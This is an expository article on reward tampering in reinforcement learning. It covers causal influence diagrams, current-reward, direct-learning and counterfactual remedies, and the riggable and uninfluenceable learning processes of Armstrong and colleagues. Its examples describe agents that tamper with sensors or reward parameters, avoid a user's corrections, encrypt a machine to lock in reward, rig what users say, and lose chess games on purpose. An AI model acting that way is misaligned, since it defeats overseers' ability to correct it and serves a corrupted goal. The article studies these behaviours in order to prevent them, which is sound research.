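# Latent-variable reward designs against reward tampering: direct learning and counterfactual reward functions

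## Why an agent may tamper with its reward, and what a latent reward changes

Reinforcement learning trains a program (the agent) by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward), and comes to favour behaviour that brings more of it. A sufficiently capable agent may find it easier to raise its reward by interfering with whatever computes it than by doing its task. Such interference is called reward tampering. Latent-variable reward designs are one family of proposals for removing the motive to tamper. A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly and that one has to infer from its effects. In these designs, the reward function is a latent variable that the agent can gather evidence about but cannot change.

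There are two main designs. Under direct learning, the agent treats the user's ratings, choices and instructions as evidence about what the user wants, and maximises the reward it expects given that evidence. Under the counterfactual design, it maximises the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) is the central text on both. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) published a revised version under the same title in *Synthese*.

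### Intended, implemented and observed reward

The usual mathematical model of an agent's situation is a Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that the next state is $s'$. A reward function $R(s)$ assigns a number to each state. The agent's policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is its rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness, and learning is a search for the policy with the highest expected total reward over an episode of $m$ steps:

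$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m} R(S_t) \;\middle|\; \pi\right]$$

In chess, for example, the reward is zero until the game ends and then 1, 0 or −1, depending on who won.

In theory, the reward function is part of the problem definition, and the agent cannot change it. In a working system, the reward comes from a program, a model trained on people's ratings, or a person pressing a button. All of these are part of the world in which the agent acts.

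The word "reward" can refer to three things. The *intended reward function* is the one that encourages the task the user wants done. The *implemented reward function* is the program or learned model that computes the agent's reward at a given time. The *observed reward* is the number the agent receives from it. Everitt and Hutter write a reward function as a fixed formula $R$ with adjustable parameters $\Theta^R$. The intended parameters are $\Theta^R_*$, the parameters implemented at time $t$ are $\Theta^R_t$, and the observed reward is $R_t = R(S_t; \Theta^R_t)$. A standard agent maximises the sum of observed rewards, whatever values the parameters have when each reward arrives, whereas the user cares about $R(S_t; \Theta^R_*)$.

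### Ways of getting reward without doing the task

Sometimes the implemented reward function is badly written. In the video game CoastRunners, the player is supposed to win a boat race, but an agent trained on the game's points learned to score more by going in a small circle and hitting the same targets repeatedly, crashing into other boats as it went. Similarly, an elevator penalized for passengers' waiting time does best by picking people up quickly and never dropping them off. Exploiting a misspecified reward in this way is called reward gaming. The agent finds a state that the reward function overvalues, without changing how the reward is computed.

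*Reward function tampering* is inappropriate influence on the implemented reward function. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the reward centres of rats' brains and let the rats press a lever for stimulation. The rats kept pressing and neglected food and sleep. Everitt and Hutter describe a hypothetical software case in which a reinforcement learner works as an automated system administrator. While monitoring a suspicious process, it notices that one variable in memory correlates perfectly with its own reward. It raises the variable by many orders of magnitude, then encrypts the machine so that nobody can lower the value again.

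When people's feedback trains the reward function, the agent can also tamper with its reward by influencing those people. It may stop the user from giving feedback while a flawed function still gives it high reward, or manipulate the user into giving feedback that raises its reward. The 2019 version treats this as a separate problem called feedback tampering. So does a survey, *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), which reserves the older word "wireheading" for an agent that rewrites the source code. The 2021 version uses a simpler classification that counts feedback tampering as reward function tampering, because both change the implemented reward function.

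*Input tampering* corrupts the information that the reward function receives about the world but leaves the function itself intact. A self-driving car might discover a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. A robot might glue a picture in front of its camera. The robot can also change what the camera shows in legitimate ways, such as turning its head, so the term covers only changes that take the relation between the world and the input outside its intended range. The 2021 version classifies input tampering as a type of gaming, in which a corrupted input causes the function to give the wrong reward.

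The distinction between gaming and reward function tampering matters more, because the two need different fixes. A designer can, at least in principle, fix a gameable function by writing a better one, but that does not help if the agent can replace the function. For example, the designer could penalize every step towards the computer on which the function runs, yet those penalties would no longer apply once the agent had replaced the function.

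The word "inappropriate" matters in these definitions because not every change to an implemented reward function is tampering. The function may change because the user corrected it, because of an accident, or because the agent set out to change it, and only the last is tampering. A good design would let the user correct the reward function and give the agent no reason to change it itself.

### How to read a causal influence diagram

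Everitt and his co-authors use a graph to find out when an agent has a reason to tamper. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines a causal influence diagram as a directed graph without cycles that has three types of node: decision nodes for the agent's choices, utility nodes for what the agent maximises, and ordinary nodes for everything else. An arrow into an ordinary node or a utility node stands for causal influence. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which marks something the agent knows when it decides. Variables without such a link are hidden from the agent at that moment.

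Their example is a system that recommends posts to a user and collects clicks. The chosen posts affect the clicks directly. They also affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect later clicks:

posts → opinions → clicks

The designers want the system to suit its posts to the user's interests without polarising the user to make clicks more predictable. They have reason to worry, because in the graph the user's opinions lie on a path from the system's decision to its utility.

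The first reading rule is that influencing a variable can be an instrumental goal (something the agent can do that raises its objective) only if the variable lies on a directed path from a decision to the reward. If no arrows lead from the variable to the reward, the agent can never gain utility by intervening on it, a condition that *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) states formally. If no arrows lead from the decision to the variable, the agent might benefit from a change but has no means of making one. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) distinguishes instrumental goals from an older notion in decision analysis, the value of control, which is the price one would pay a hypothetical wizard to set a variable. A farmer would pay the wizard for rain, but the wish for rain does not help predict what the farmer will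 do, and incentives are useful here only if they predict behaviour.

The formal test behind the rule keeps the actual decision fixed but gives the variable $X$ the value it would have had under some other decision $d$. If this can change the utility, the agent has some control over its utility through $X$. In the example, this means working out how many clicks the default posts would get from a user whose opinions polarising posts had already shaped.

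The second rule applies when every path from a variable to the reward passes through one of the agent's later actions. The variable then affects the reward only by informing those actions, so the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. Someone who checks a thermometer before dressing gains nothing by heating it, though it may be worth wiping the glass to read it more easily. If at least one path reaches the reward without going through the agent's actions, the agent may have a reason to push the variable in a particular direction.

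Both rules are better at ruling incentives out than at establishing them. Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that their graphical criterion for instrumental control is sound and complete. Soundness means that if the graph has no suitable path, no assignment of probabilities and rewards to that graph can create the incentive. Completeness means that if the path exists, at least one assignment creates the incentive, though the actual system's assignment may not. For instance, if the reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, the agent gains nothing by altering it, even though the path exists.

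The proofs also cover only diagrams with a single decision. That is enough to model the choice of a whole policy in a Markov decision process, but diagrams with several decisions need an extra step, such as fixing the later policies in advance. If the designer leaves out an arrow that exists in reality, the diagram may also show no incentive where there is one. Finally, an incentive describes what the objective favours, and so what one should expect as capability grows without limit. What a particular agent does also depends on its training algorithm, training data and random seed.

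### Rocks, diamonds and a changeable reward

The standard worked example is a small gridworld in the manner of the puzzle game Sokoban. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds about, and some of the tiles form a goal area. The intended task is to gather diamonds there and to keep rocks out. To put the reward function within the agent's reach, Everitt and Hutter place its two parameters on the grid as tiles. The reward at each step is

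$$R_t = \Theta^R_{\text{diamond}} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta^R_{\text{rock}} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

and each parameter flips between +1 and −1 when the agent steps on its tile. The intended values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks.

Suppose one diamond and two rocks are within easy reach. With the parameters at their intended values, the agent does best by bringing only the diamond to the goal area, for a reward of 1 at every step from then on. Adding the rocks would reduce the reward to 1 − 2 = −1. But if the agent first steps on the rock tile, the same three objects give 1 + 2 = 3 per step, or 30 over the last ten steps of an episode, compared with 10 for the diamond alone. The detour to the tile and pushing the rocks take time, so tampering may not increase the total reward in a very short episode. In a long episode it does, and the agent leaves rocks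 in the goal area that the user did not want there.

The 2021 version of the grid also has a user, whom the agent can visit, and a visit corrects the parameters to their intended values. *Causal Machine Learning* describes the intended behaviour as neither walking around the user nor stepping on a parameter tile. A standard agent does both. It sets both parameters to +1, collects everything, and avoids the user, because a visit would turn every rock in the goal area from a gain into a loss. Its objective does not penalise correction itself, but correction lowers the observed reward, which the agent maximises.

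In the diagram of this grid the full state splits into the parameters $\Theta^R_t$ and the rest of the world $S_t$, which comprises the agent's position and all the other tiles. Two routes lead from the first action to the next reward:

$$A_1 \rightarrow S_2 \rightarrow R_2 \qquad\qquad A_1 \rightarrow \Theta^R_2 \rightarrow R_2$$

On the route through $S_2$, the agent earns reward legitimately, by moving objects. The route through $\Theta^R_2$ is the tampering route, and the second reading rule does not exclude it because it passes through none of the agent's later actions. The graph cannot distinguish a correction by the user from tampering, since both follow the arrow from $A_1$ to $\Theta^R_2$. They differ in who initiated the change and whom it serves.

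The diagram assumes, for simplicity, that the reward parameters do not directly affect the rest of the world. This holds in the grid, where flipping a tile does not move any rocks. It would fail among agents that can read one another's source code, because an agent could change its own reward function to make a credible promise. The assumption also matters for the remedies, because an extra arrow from the parameters to the later state would open a new path to the reward.

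### Taking the reward function off the path

One way to prevent tampering is to isolate or encrypt the reward function, which removes the arrow from the agent's actions to $\Theta^R_2$ in the diagram. Everitt and Hutter doubt that such protections will hold indefinitely as agents become more capable. They instead look for changes to the objective that would give an agent nothing to gain from tampering, even if it could reach the reward function.

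All but one of the remedies in the 2021 version use at least one of two methods. The first is to judge the future by the *current* value of the sensitive variable. In current-reward optimisation, the agent predicts what its actions will lead to and scores the prediction with the reward function implemented now, which no later action can change. The second method is to make the reward function a latent variable that the agent cannot influence. The exception is a reward computed from the agent's whole record of actions and observations, which helps only against input tampering. The table compares the parameters that different agents use at step $t$ to score a predicted state at a later step $k$.

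| Agent | Value of a predicted state | Can the agent still change the parameters? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $R(S_k; \Theta^R_k)$, implemented at step $k$ | Yes |
| Current-reward optimisation | $R(S_k; \Theta^R_t)$, implemented now | No, they are already settled |
| Direct learning | $R(S_k; \Theta^R_*)$, intended by the user | No, they are a fact about the user |
| Counterfactual reward function | $R(S_k; \tilde{\Theta}^R_k)$, as a fixed safe policy would have left them | No, the agent's actual policy does not enter into them |

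A latent reward removes the incentive to tamper and also gives the agent a reason to learn what the user wants, as the grid shows. Suppose the agent knows that diamonds are worth +1 to the user but thinks rocks are equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. Bringing in all three objects then yields 3 or −1 per step, an average of 1, and bringing in only the diamond also yields 1. Stepping on the rock tile changes neither figure, because the tile has no effect on what the user wants. If visiting the user reveals the truth, however, the agent can bring in everything when rocks are welcome, for a reward of 3, and only the diamond when they are not, for a reward of 1. This raises the average from 1 to 2. The user's answer affects the agent's objective only through the agent's later actions, so by the second reading rule, the agent wants the answer only to be informative. An answer obtained by pressure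 or trickery would be less useful to the agent, provided it understands how the answer came about.

Everitt, Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna (2021) conclude that both approaches have drawbacks. An agent that relies on its current values has to deal with time-inconsistency, since it may work towards one goal today and undo that work tomorrow if its reward function changes. They also note that "latent variables are harder to specify and more computationally expensive to optimize".

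Both complaints arise because the intended reward function is a latent variable. The implemented reward function is usually a program, and an agent with access to it can run it on any imagined state. The intended reward function does not exist as a program, so the designer has to supply a probability distribution over what it might be and a model of how the user's words and choices depend on it. An error in either can mislead the agent about what the user wants. Planning also takes more computation, because for each future the agent considers, it has to work out what it would have learned about the user along the way and score that future accordingly.

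## When reward learning is beyond the agent's influence

A latent reward function removes the motive to tamper only if the agent's actions do not affect which reward function it ends up with. This condition is easy to draw in a diagram but harder to guarantee in a system that learns what to value while it acts. Asking the user a question may reveal what they want, but a leading question may also determine the answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) states two mathematical conditions on such a learning process. The process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment. It is *unriggable*, a weaker condition, if the agent cannot shift the learned reward function in any direction on average.

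A small change to a system can destroy the stronger condition, even though the condition may seem too obvious to need stating. One commenter on *uninfluenceable agents*, an earlier post about a version of it, imagined advocates of value learning replying that of course a learning process should have this property. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that guards the secret part of a forum and gets reward for admitting users who have a right to enter, which it checks by asking for a password. The process is uninfluenceable as long as the bot can only ask. If the bot can also write freely to users, it can get more reward by telling them the password and then asking for it.

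### Histories, environments and learning processes

The agent takes an action $a$, receives an observation $o$, and repeats this $n$ times. Its history after $m$ rounds is $h_m = a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 \dots a_m o_m$, and a history of length $n$ is complete. An environment $\mu$ gives the probability of each next observation, given the history so far and the latest action. The agent does not know which environment it is in. It starts with a prior $\xi$, a probability distribution over a set $\mathcal{M}$ of environments, and updates it by Bayes' rule, so $P(\mu \mid h_m, \xi)$ is the probability it assigns to $\mu$ after the history $h_m$.

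Here a reward function $R$ assigns one number to a complete history, the total reward for the episode, whereas Everitt and Hutter's assigns a number to each state. A learning process $\rho$ gives a probability distribution over reward functions for every complete history, written $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$. This definition is broad enough to cover both an agent that infers the user's wishes from months of conversation and one that writes its own reward function on a piece of paper and then follows it.

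The agent knows $\rho$ and looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest value:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R(h_n)$$

Each history is scored with the reward functions the agent would have learned by the end of it. An action can therefore raise the value either by leading to a history that scores well or by changing which reward function is used to score it.

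### The two conditions

A learning process is uninfluenceable, for a given prior, if there is a distribution $\eta$ over reward functions that depends on the environment alone and that yields $\rho$ once the agent's beliefs about the environment are taken into account:

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)\, P(R \mid \eta, \mu)$$

The environment determines the reward function, or at least the probability of each candidate, and the history only helps the agent work out which environment it is in.

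The definition of unriggable needs an average of reward functions. One can add reward functions and multiply them by numbers, so the weighted average

$$e_\rho(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R$$

is again a reward function, the one that the agent expects after the history $h_n$. The process is unriggable if, from every partial history $h_m$, the quantity

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

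is the same for every policy $\pi$. Otherwise it is riggable.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. To see why, substitute the first definition into the second. The policy then appears only in the sum $\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)$, which is the belief in $\mu$ that the agent expects to hold at the end. For a Bayesian, this expected belief always equals the present belief, $P(\mu \mid h_m, \xi)$, whatever the agent plans to do. The whole expression reduces to

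$$\sum_{\mu \in \mathcal{M}} P(\mu \mid h_m, \xi)\, e_\eta(\mu)$$

where $e_\eta(\mu)$ is the average reward function in environment $\mu$. The policy has dropped out.

Since the policy makes no difference under an unriggable process, the expected reward function also has a definite value $e_\rho(h_m)$ in the middle of an episode. For every action $a$ it satisfies

$$e_\rho(h_m) = \sum_o P(o \mid h_m a, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_m a o)$$

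so it is a martingale, a random quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. A gambler's fortune in a fair game is the usual example. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a companion post to the paper, illustrates the property with a tossed coin that determines the agent's reward function. If the agent looks at the coin, it becomes certain of one function or the other, with equal chances. If it does not look, it stays undecided between them. The average is the same in both cases, though the variance differs, so the agent can choose how much it learns. But if it can also turn the coin to heads by hand, it can move the average, and the process is riggable.

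### Banker or doctor

In the paper's running example, a child unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor asks one parent and takes the answer as final. In the single round, the child chooses action M (ask the mother) or F (ask the father) and hears B (banker) or D (doctor). The banker reward function $R_B$ is easier to satisfy, so it gives a reward of 10 after any history, while the doctor reward function $R_D$ gives 1. The four environments differ in how the parents would answer. In $\mu_{BD}$, for example, the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor". The learning process is the same throughout, and only the child's prior changes.

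| Prior | Expected reward function after asking the mother | After asking the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents agree: $\mu_{BB}$ and $\mu_{DD}$, ½ each | $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ | $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ | Uninfluenceable |
| Independent answers: all four environments, ¼ each | $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ | $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ | Unriggable but influenceable |
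| Known disagreement: $\mu_{BD}$ for certain | $R_B$ | $R_D$ | Riggable |

When the parents agree, there is a fact about the right career, and either parent will reveal it. The distribution $\eta$ assigns $R_B$ to $\mu_{BB}$ and $R_D$ to $\mu_{DD}$.

With independent answers the averages are the same as before, yet no suitable $\eta$ exists. Suppose that one did. Write $p_{BB}$ and $p_{BD}$ for the probabilities that it would give to $R_B$ in $\mu_{BB}$ and $\mu_{BD}$. If the mother answers "banker", these two environments are equally likely and $R_B$ is certain, so

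$$\tfrac12 \left( p_{BB} + p_{BD} \right) = 1$$

No probability exceeds 1, so both must equal 1, and the right career in $\mu_{BD}$ is certainly banking. If the father answers "doctor", $\mu_{DD}$ and $\mu_{BD}$ are equally likely and $R_D$ is certain, so by the same reasoning the right career in $\mu_{BD}$ is certainly medicine, which contradicts the first conclusion. When the parents disagree, there is no fact about the right career for the child to discover, and the choice of whom to ask determines it.

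Under known disagreement, the child simply chooses its own reward function. It asks the mother, because 10 is more than 1.

A learning process can sound careful and still be riggable. *Learning and manipulating learning* adapts the riddle of two guards, one of whom always lies, to an AI that wants to know whether people prefer cake or death. Asking a random guard and obeying the answer counts as proper learning, even though that guard may be the liar. The answer is still evidence about a fixed fact, though not the one the designer had in mind. A more careful AI would first make sure which guard is honest, then ask that guard and obey. But suppose it is almost sure the red guard is honest and will say "cake", while death is easier to bring about. It can walk away before it becomes certain, or force the guard to say "death".

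### An agent that swaps its reward for an easier one

An agent cannot change the average reward function in an unriggable learning process, but it may still be able to manipulate the process in other ways. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides its side. If the coin lands heads, the agent plays white and its reward function is $R_{\text{white}}$, which equals 1 if white wins. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and its reward function is $R_{\text{black}} = 1 - R_{\text{white}}$. Before the toss, the agent can press a switch that exchanges the two reward functions but not the sides.

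The process is unriggable because the agent ends up with each reward function half the time, whether or not it presses the switch. The agent will still press it, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one. Against an equal opponent, and ignoring draws, honest play gives an average reward of about 0.5. After pressing the switch, the agent can get close to 1 by deliberately losing every game. The switch pairs each side with the wrong reward, but the unriggability test doesn't detect this because it averages over all games, whichever side the agent plays. The value formula accounts for the mismatch because it scores each game with the reward function learned in that game.

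A household robot could exploit the same gap without reversing anything. Suppose its user will decide later whether it should cook or tidy, and each is equally likely. If the robot instead tosses a coin now and sets its reward function by the result, the average reward function doesn't change. The robot may prefer the coin toss because it can start work at once, but the user's decision no longer affects what it is rewarded for.

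### When an unriggable process amounts to an uninfluenceable one

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable process with the same expected reward function after every history. The construction uses a new prior that leaves the probability of every observation unchanged. It may also require a larger set of environments, and the set of all deterministic environments is always large enough. Since a policy's value depends on the learning process only through the expected reward function, the best behaviour is the same under both processes.

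For the child with independent answers, the original four environments are enough, provided $\eta$ may assign new reward functions to them:

- $\mu_{BB}$: $\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D$
- $\mu_{DD}$: $\tfrac32 R_D - \tfrac12 R_B$
- $\mu_{BD}$ and $\mu_{DB}$: $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$

If the mother says "banker", the average over $\mu_{BB}$ and $\mu_{BD}$ is $R_B$, as it should be. The earlier contradiction does not arise, because it depended on every environment yielding one of the two original functions. Assigning $2R_B$ to $\mu_{BB}$, $2R_D$ to $\mu_{DD}$ and zero to the other two works equally well, so the solution is not unique. Nobody intended any of these functions as a career goal, which is a reason not to read too much into the equivalence.

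Sometimes the construction needs impossible environments. Suppose both parents write down their answers, the child chooses whom to obey, and then the child sees both notes. The child then knows which of the four environments it is in, so averaging over them cannot hide the conflict in $\mu_{BD}$. The proof therefore adds twelve environments in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. All sixteen environments receive equal probability, and the effects of the choice on the notes cancel out in the predictions.

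A later post, *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, gives a more intuitive version in which a ghost has a firm opinion about the child's career. Whichever parent the child asks, the ghost possesses that parent and gives its own answer. The child sees the same answers with the same probabilities as before, but a single fact, the ghost's opinion, now determines them, so the process is uninfluenceable.

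The two stories differ once the child gets extra information. The original process is unriggable only while $\mu_{BD}$ and $\mu_{DB}$ are equally likely. If the child finds the mother's diary and learns that she would say "doctor", asking her is worth 1, while asking the father is still worth 5.5 on average. The child now has a reason to ask the father instead, so the process has become riggable. The ghost's diary would change the child's expectations about both parents equally. According to the post, an unriggable process that stays unriggable under extra information is uninfluenceable.

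The equivalence also leaves the chess player's behaviour unchanged. Suppose that a hidden fact determines which colour ought to win, that the coin shows heads when this is white, and that pressing the switch reverses how the coin lands. The process is then uninfluenceable, but heads still comes up half the time, and the agent still presses the switch and deliberately loses. In that imaginary world, this makes sense because the agent arranges to play the side that ought to lose. In the real game, the switch has no effect on the coin. Whether a process counts as uninfluenceable thus depends on which environments the prior admits, and classifying it this way offers little protection if those environments misrepresent the actual causes. In a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, Koen Holtman raises the related concern that if the reward function is plainly open to influence, a prior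 that rules this out may lead to unsafe or very inefficient behaviour.

### Giving up reward with certainty

Riggable processes can lead to behaviour that is bad by every standard the agent might adopt. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions, and the child knows that she will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Asking the father is better whichever function is right, yielding 10 rather than 9 under $R_B$ and 1 rather than 0 under $R_D$. But the child compares 9, from asking the mother and becoming a banker, with 1, from asking the father and becoming a doctor, so it asks the mother.

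Armstrong and colleagues say that one policy sacrifices reward with certainty to another if, under every reward function the learning process could produce, the first policy's best possible outcome is worse than the second's worst.

An agent that acts optimally under an unriggable process never sacrifices reward in this way. Suppose its policy sacrificed reward relative to some alternative. Then for each reward function there would be a threshold that every outcome of the alternative exceeds and every outcome of the agent's policy falls short of. An average of reward functions also has such a threshold, which is the average of the individual thresholds. Because the process is unriggable, both policies lead to the same average reward function and hence to the same threshold. The alternative's value is above this threshold and the value of the agent's policy is below it, which contradicts the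 assumption that the agent's policy is optimal.

A process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of it makes the optimal policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces the reward functions with others while preserving their weighted averages. The proof starts from a point where two actions, $a$ and $a'$, lead to different expected reward functions. It relabels the functions so that each one gives 1 less reward after $a$ than after $a'$. Under the new labels, the function the agent expects to learn by taking $a$ gives a reward of 1 after $a$, and the function it expects to learn by taking $a'$ gives 0 after $a'$. The agent therefore takes $a$, even though $a'$ would earn 1 more under every reward function.

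Not every agent with a riggable process harms itself. In the original example, without the extra cost, the child loses nothing by asking the mother. The theorem shows that the learning process itself does not prevent the sacrifice, and that only the particular rewards can. In the paper's grid experiments, agents with riggable processes asked questions whose answers they could already predict, or avoided asking at all.

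### The same conditions in a causal diagram

To compare this formalism with Everitt and Hutter's diagrams, we can split each observation into the state $S_t$, which the reward function scores, and the user-provided data $D_t$, which provide evidence about the reward function. The learning process $\rho$ corresponds to the procedure that turns the data into an estimate of the reward function. The intended parameters $\Theta^R_*$ belong to the unknown environment, because the agent can learn about them only through what it observes. Together, $\mu$ and $\eta$ correspond to the world's dynamics and $\Theta^R_*$, but they don't match one to one, because Armstrong's $\mu$ already includes how the user will respond, which leaves less for $\eta$ to specify.

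For a learning process in general, the diagram contains the path

policy → history → reward function → reward

and by the first reading rule the agent may have a reason to influence its reward function. In an uninfluenceable process, the arrow into the reward function comes from the environment instead:

environment → reward function → reward

The history still affects the reward, because the reward function scores the history. Direct learning and the counterfactual design both have this structure, and Armstrong and colleagues confirm that they are uninfluenceable in their sense. Armstrong and colleagues also show that the counterfactual construction can make any learning process uninfluenceable.

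Unriggability cannot be shown in such a diagram. The child whose parents answer independently and the child whose parents are known to disagree have the same diagram, in which the choice of parent affects the reward function. The two cases differ only in their probabilities, which the diagram omits.

The literature does not use these terms consistently. The 2021 version of Everitt and Hutter's paper calls a process uninfluenceable if its expected output is the same whatever the agent does, which is Armstrong's definition of unriggable. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers a person whose reward function may change over time, and calls the reward uninfluenceable if every policy leads to the same distribution of changes as a baseline policy of doing nothing. This definition concerns how far a system can affect a person rather than how the system learns.

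A learning process can meet the strict definition and still give the agent a bad goal. In Holtman's example, the agent always adopts a reward function that measures how much the human teacher smiles. The process is trivially uninfluenceable because no action can change which function the agent adopts, but the agent has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. Holtman thinks the approach is probably a dead end unless further constraints separate the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment. The example does not refute the theorems, which concern the learning process and not the merits of the reward function it produces. In the terms used earlier, the agent is gaming a badly chosen reward function without tampering with it. But the definition of "uninfluenceable" is narrower than the word suggests, because the agent can still influence the teacher.

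The condition also requires designers to specify the learning process in detail before the agent starts. Even "ask a parent" requires definitions of "ask" and "parent" that the agent can apply to its observations. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, which is a reason not to leave such details open and correct the process as problems appear.

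## Direct learning: the intended reward as an unknown fact

Direct learning is uninfluenceable by construction, because the designer treats the intended reward function as a fact that no action can alter. The agent starts with a prior over possible intended reward functions and a likelihood, which is the assumed probability of each piece of user-provided data given an intended reward function and a situation. Bayes' rule then determines what the agent should conclude from anything the user says or does. The agent treats the output of a reward program only as possible evidence about the intended reward function.

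The design took about seven years to reach this form, and one of the early versions fails in an instructive way.

### Dewey's value learners

In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed agents that he called value learners. A value learner does not know which utility function it should maximise (a utility function here plays the part of a reward function for a complete history). It has a set of candidates $U$ and a rule for assigning them probabilities in the light of its history. In the notation used above for histories, after the history $h_{k-1}$ it chooses

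$$a_k = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_{k-1} a) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h_n)\, U(h_n)$$

Under the rule, as the blog post *value learners and wireheading* explains it, the agent considers every complete history that could follow an action. It scores each history with the candidates, weighting each candidate by the probability the agent would assign it at the end of that history. The weights therefore differ between histories.

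Armstrong and colleagues' formula for the value of a policy has the same form, with a learning process $\rho$ in place of $P(U \mid h_n)$. Dewey's rule therefore covers riggable processes as well as uninfluenceable ones. The designer decides what counts as evidence about $U$, and the formula does not require the two probability distributions to be consistent with each other. If the designer specifies by hand that rocks are worth +1 whenever the user says "rocks are fine", and the agent's model of the world predicts that it can get the user to say this, the agent will do so.

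The gap closes if both distributions come from a single model, in which the probability of each observation may depend on $U$:

$$P(U \mid h_n) \propto P(U) \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(o_k \mid h_{k-1} a_k, U)$$

The agent uses the same assumptions to predict what the user will say and to interpret it. If it expects a particular answer no matter what the user wants, that answer has the same likelihood under every $U$ and doesn't change the agent's belief about $U$. Whatever policy the agent follows, its expected final belief equals its current belief, as for any Bayesian agent.

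### The reward signal as evidence

Dewey did not say where the evidence would come from. A reinforcement learner already receives a stream of evidence in the form of rewards. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proposed that an agent use the reward signal to learn a utility function and then maximise that function.

The model has one action and one reward. The action $a$ leads to a state $s$. A person with the true utility function $u^*$ assesses this state, and the assessment is the inner reward $\check{r} = u^*(s)$. The agent sees only the observed reward $r$ from its sensor. The observed reward equals the inner reward unless the agent has altered the sensor, whose condition is part of the state $s$.

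The agent has a world model $B$, which predicts states and observed rewards, and a belief $C$ over utility functions. When it observes $r$ in state $s$, it keeps the functions for which $u(s) = r$ and discards the rest. An action has the value

$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} B(r \mid s)\, \bar{u}(s, r), \qquad \bar{u}(s, r) = \sum_{u} C(u \mid s, r)\, u(s)$$

where $\bar{u}(s, r)$ is the utility that the agent expects state $s$ to have once it has seen the reward $r$. This looks like a value learner, but it is an ordinary reinforcement learner in disguise. Every function that survives the observation assigns exactly $r$ to the state, so $\bar{u}(s, r)$ equals $r$, and $V(a)$ is just the expected observed reward.

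In the paper's example, a chess-playing agent can bring about either a neutral state or a loss. It considers two utility functions, $u_1$ being the true one.

| Utility function | Prior probability | Neutral state | Agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| $u_2$ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The neutral state is worth 0 under both $u_1$ and $u_2$. But the agent can also lose and set its sensor to always report 1. Under $u_1$ a loss would have produced −1, so the report of 1 rules out $u_1$. The agent becomes certain of $u_2$, under which losing is worth 1. It therefore loses on purpose and tampers with the sensor to create evidence that losing was the goal.

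The two distributions disagree about the altered sensor. The world model $B$ predicts a reward of 1 with certainty, whereas $C$ gives it a probability of only 1/3, since that is the chance that a loss really has utility 1. Everitt and Hutter use this disagreement as an alarm. They permit only actions that lead to states in which $B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$ for every reward $r$. For such actions the expected posterior equals the prior:

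$$\sum_r B(r \mid s)\, C(u \mid s, r) = \sum_r C(r \mid s)\, \frac{C(u)\, C(r \mid s, u)}{C(r \mid s)} = C(u)$$

and the value reduces to

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s)$$

The observed reward no longer enters the calculation. Losing now has an expected value of $\tfrac23 \cdot (-1) + \tfrac13 \cdot 1 = -\tfrac13$, so the agent prefers the neutral state.

The requirement that the expected posterior equal the prior adapts a principle from Stuart Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), which studies when an agent that learns its values has a motive to interfere with how they are selected. Everitt and Hutter illustrate the requirement with a fridge. Deciding to look inside should not change a person's belief about whether there is milk, but seeing milk should. An agent that alters its sensor is like someone who opens the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front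 of their eyes.

The rule was also tested in a toy simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor settings. A standard agent always chose a sensor stuck at the maximum reward of 3. The constrained agent chose among the permitted states, which under most simulation settings were only those with a working sensor. The simulation does little more than check the algebra, because the agent could go straight to any state and had nothing to learn over time.

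The rule removes the motive to alter the sensor but does not forbid every alteration. For instance, a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test in the neutral chess state because both utility functions give 0 there. The rule needs $B$ and $C$ to agree whenever the sensor works, and the paper leaves open how to guarantee this in general.

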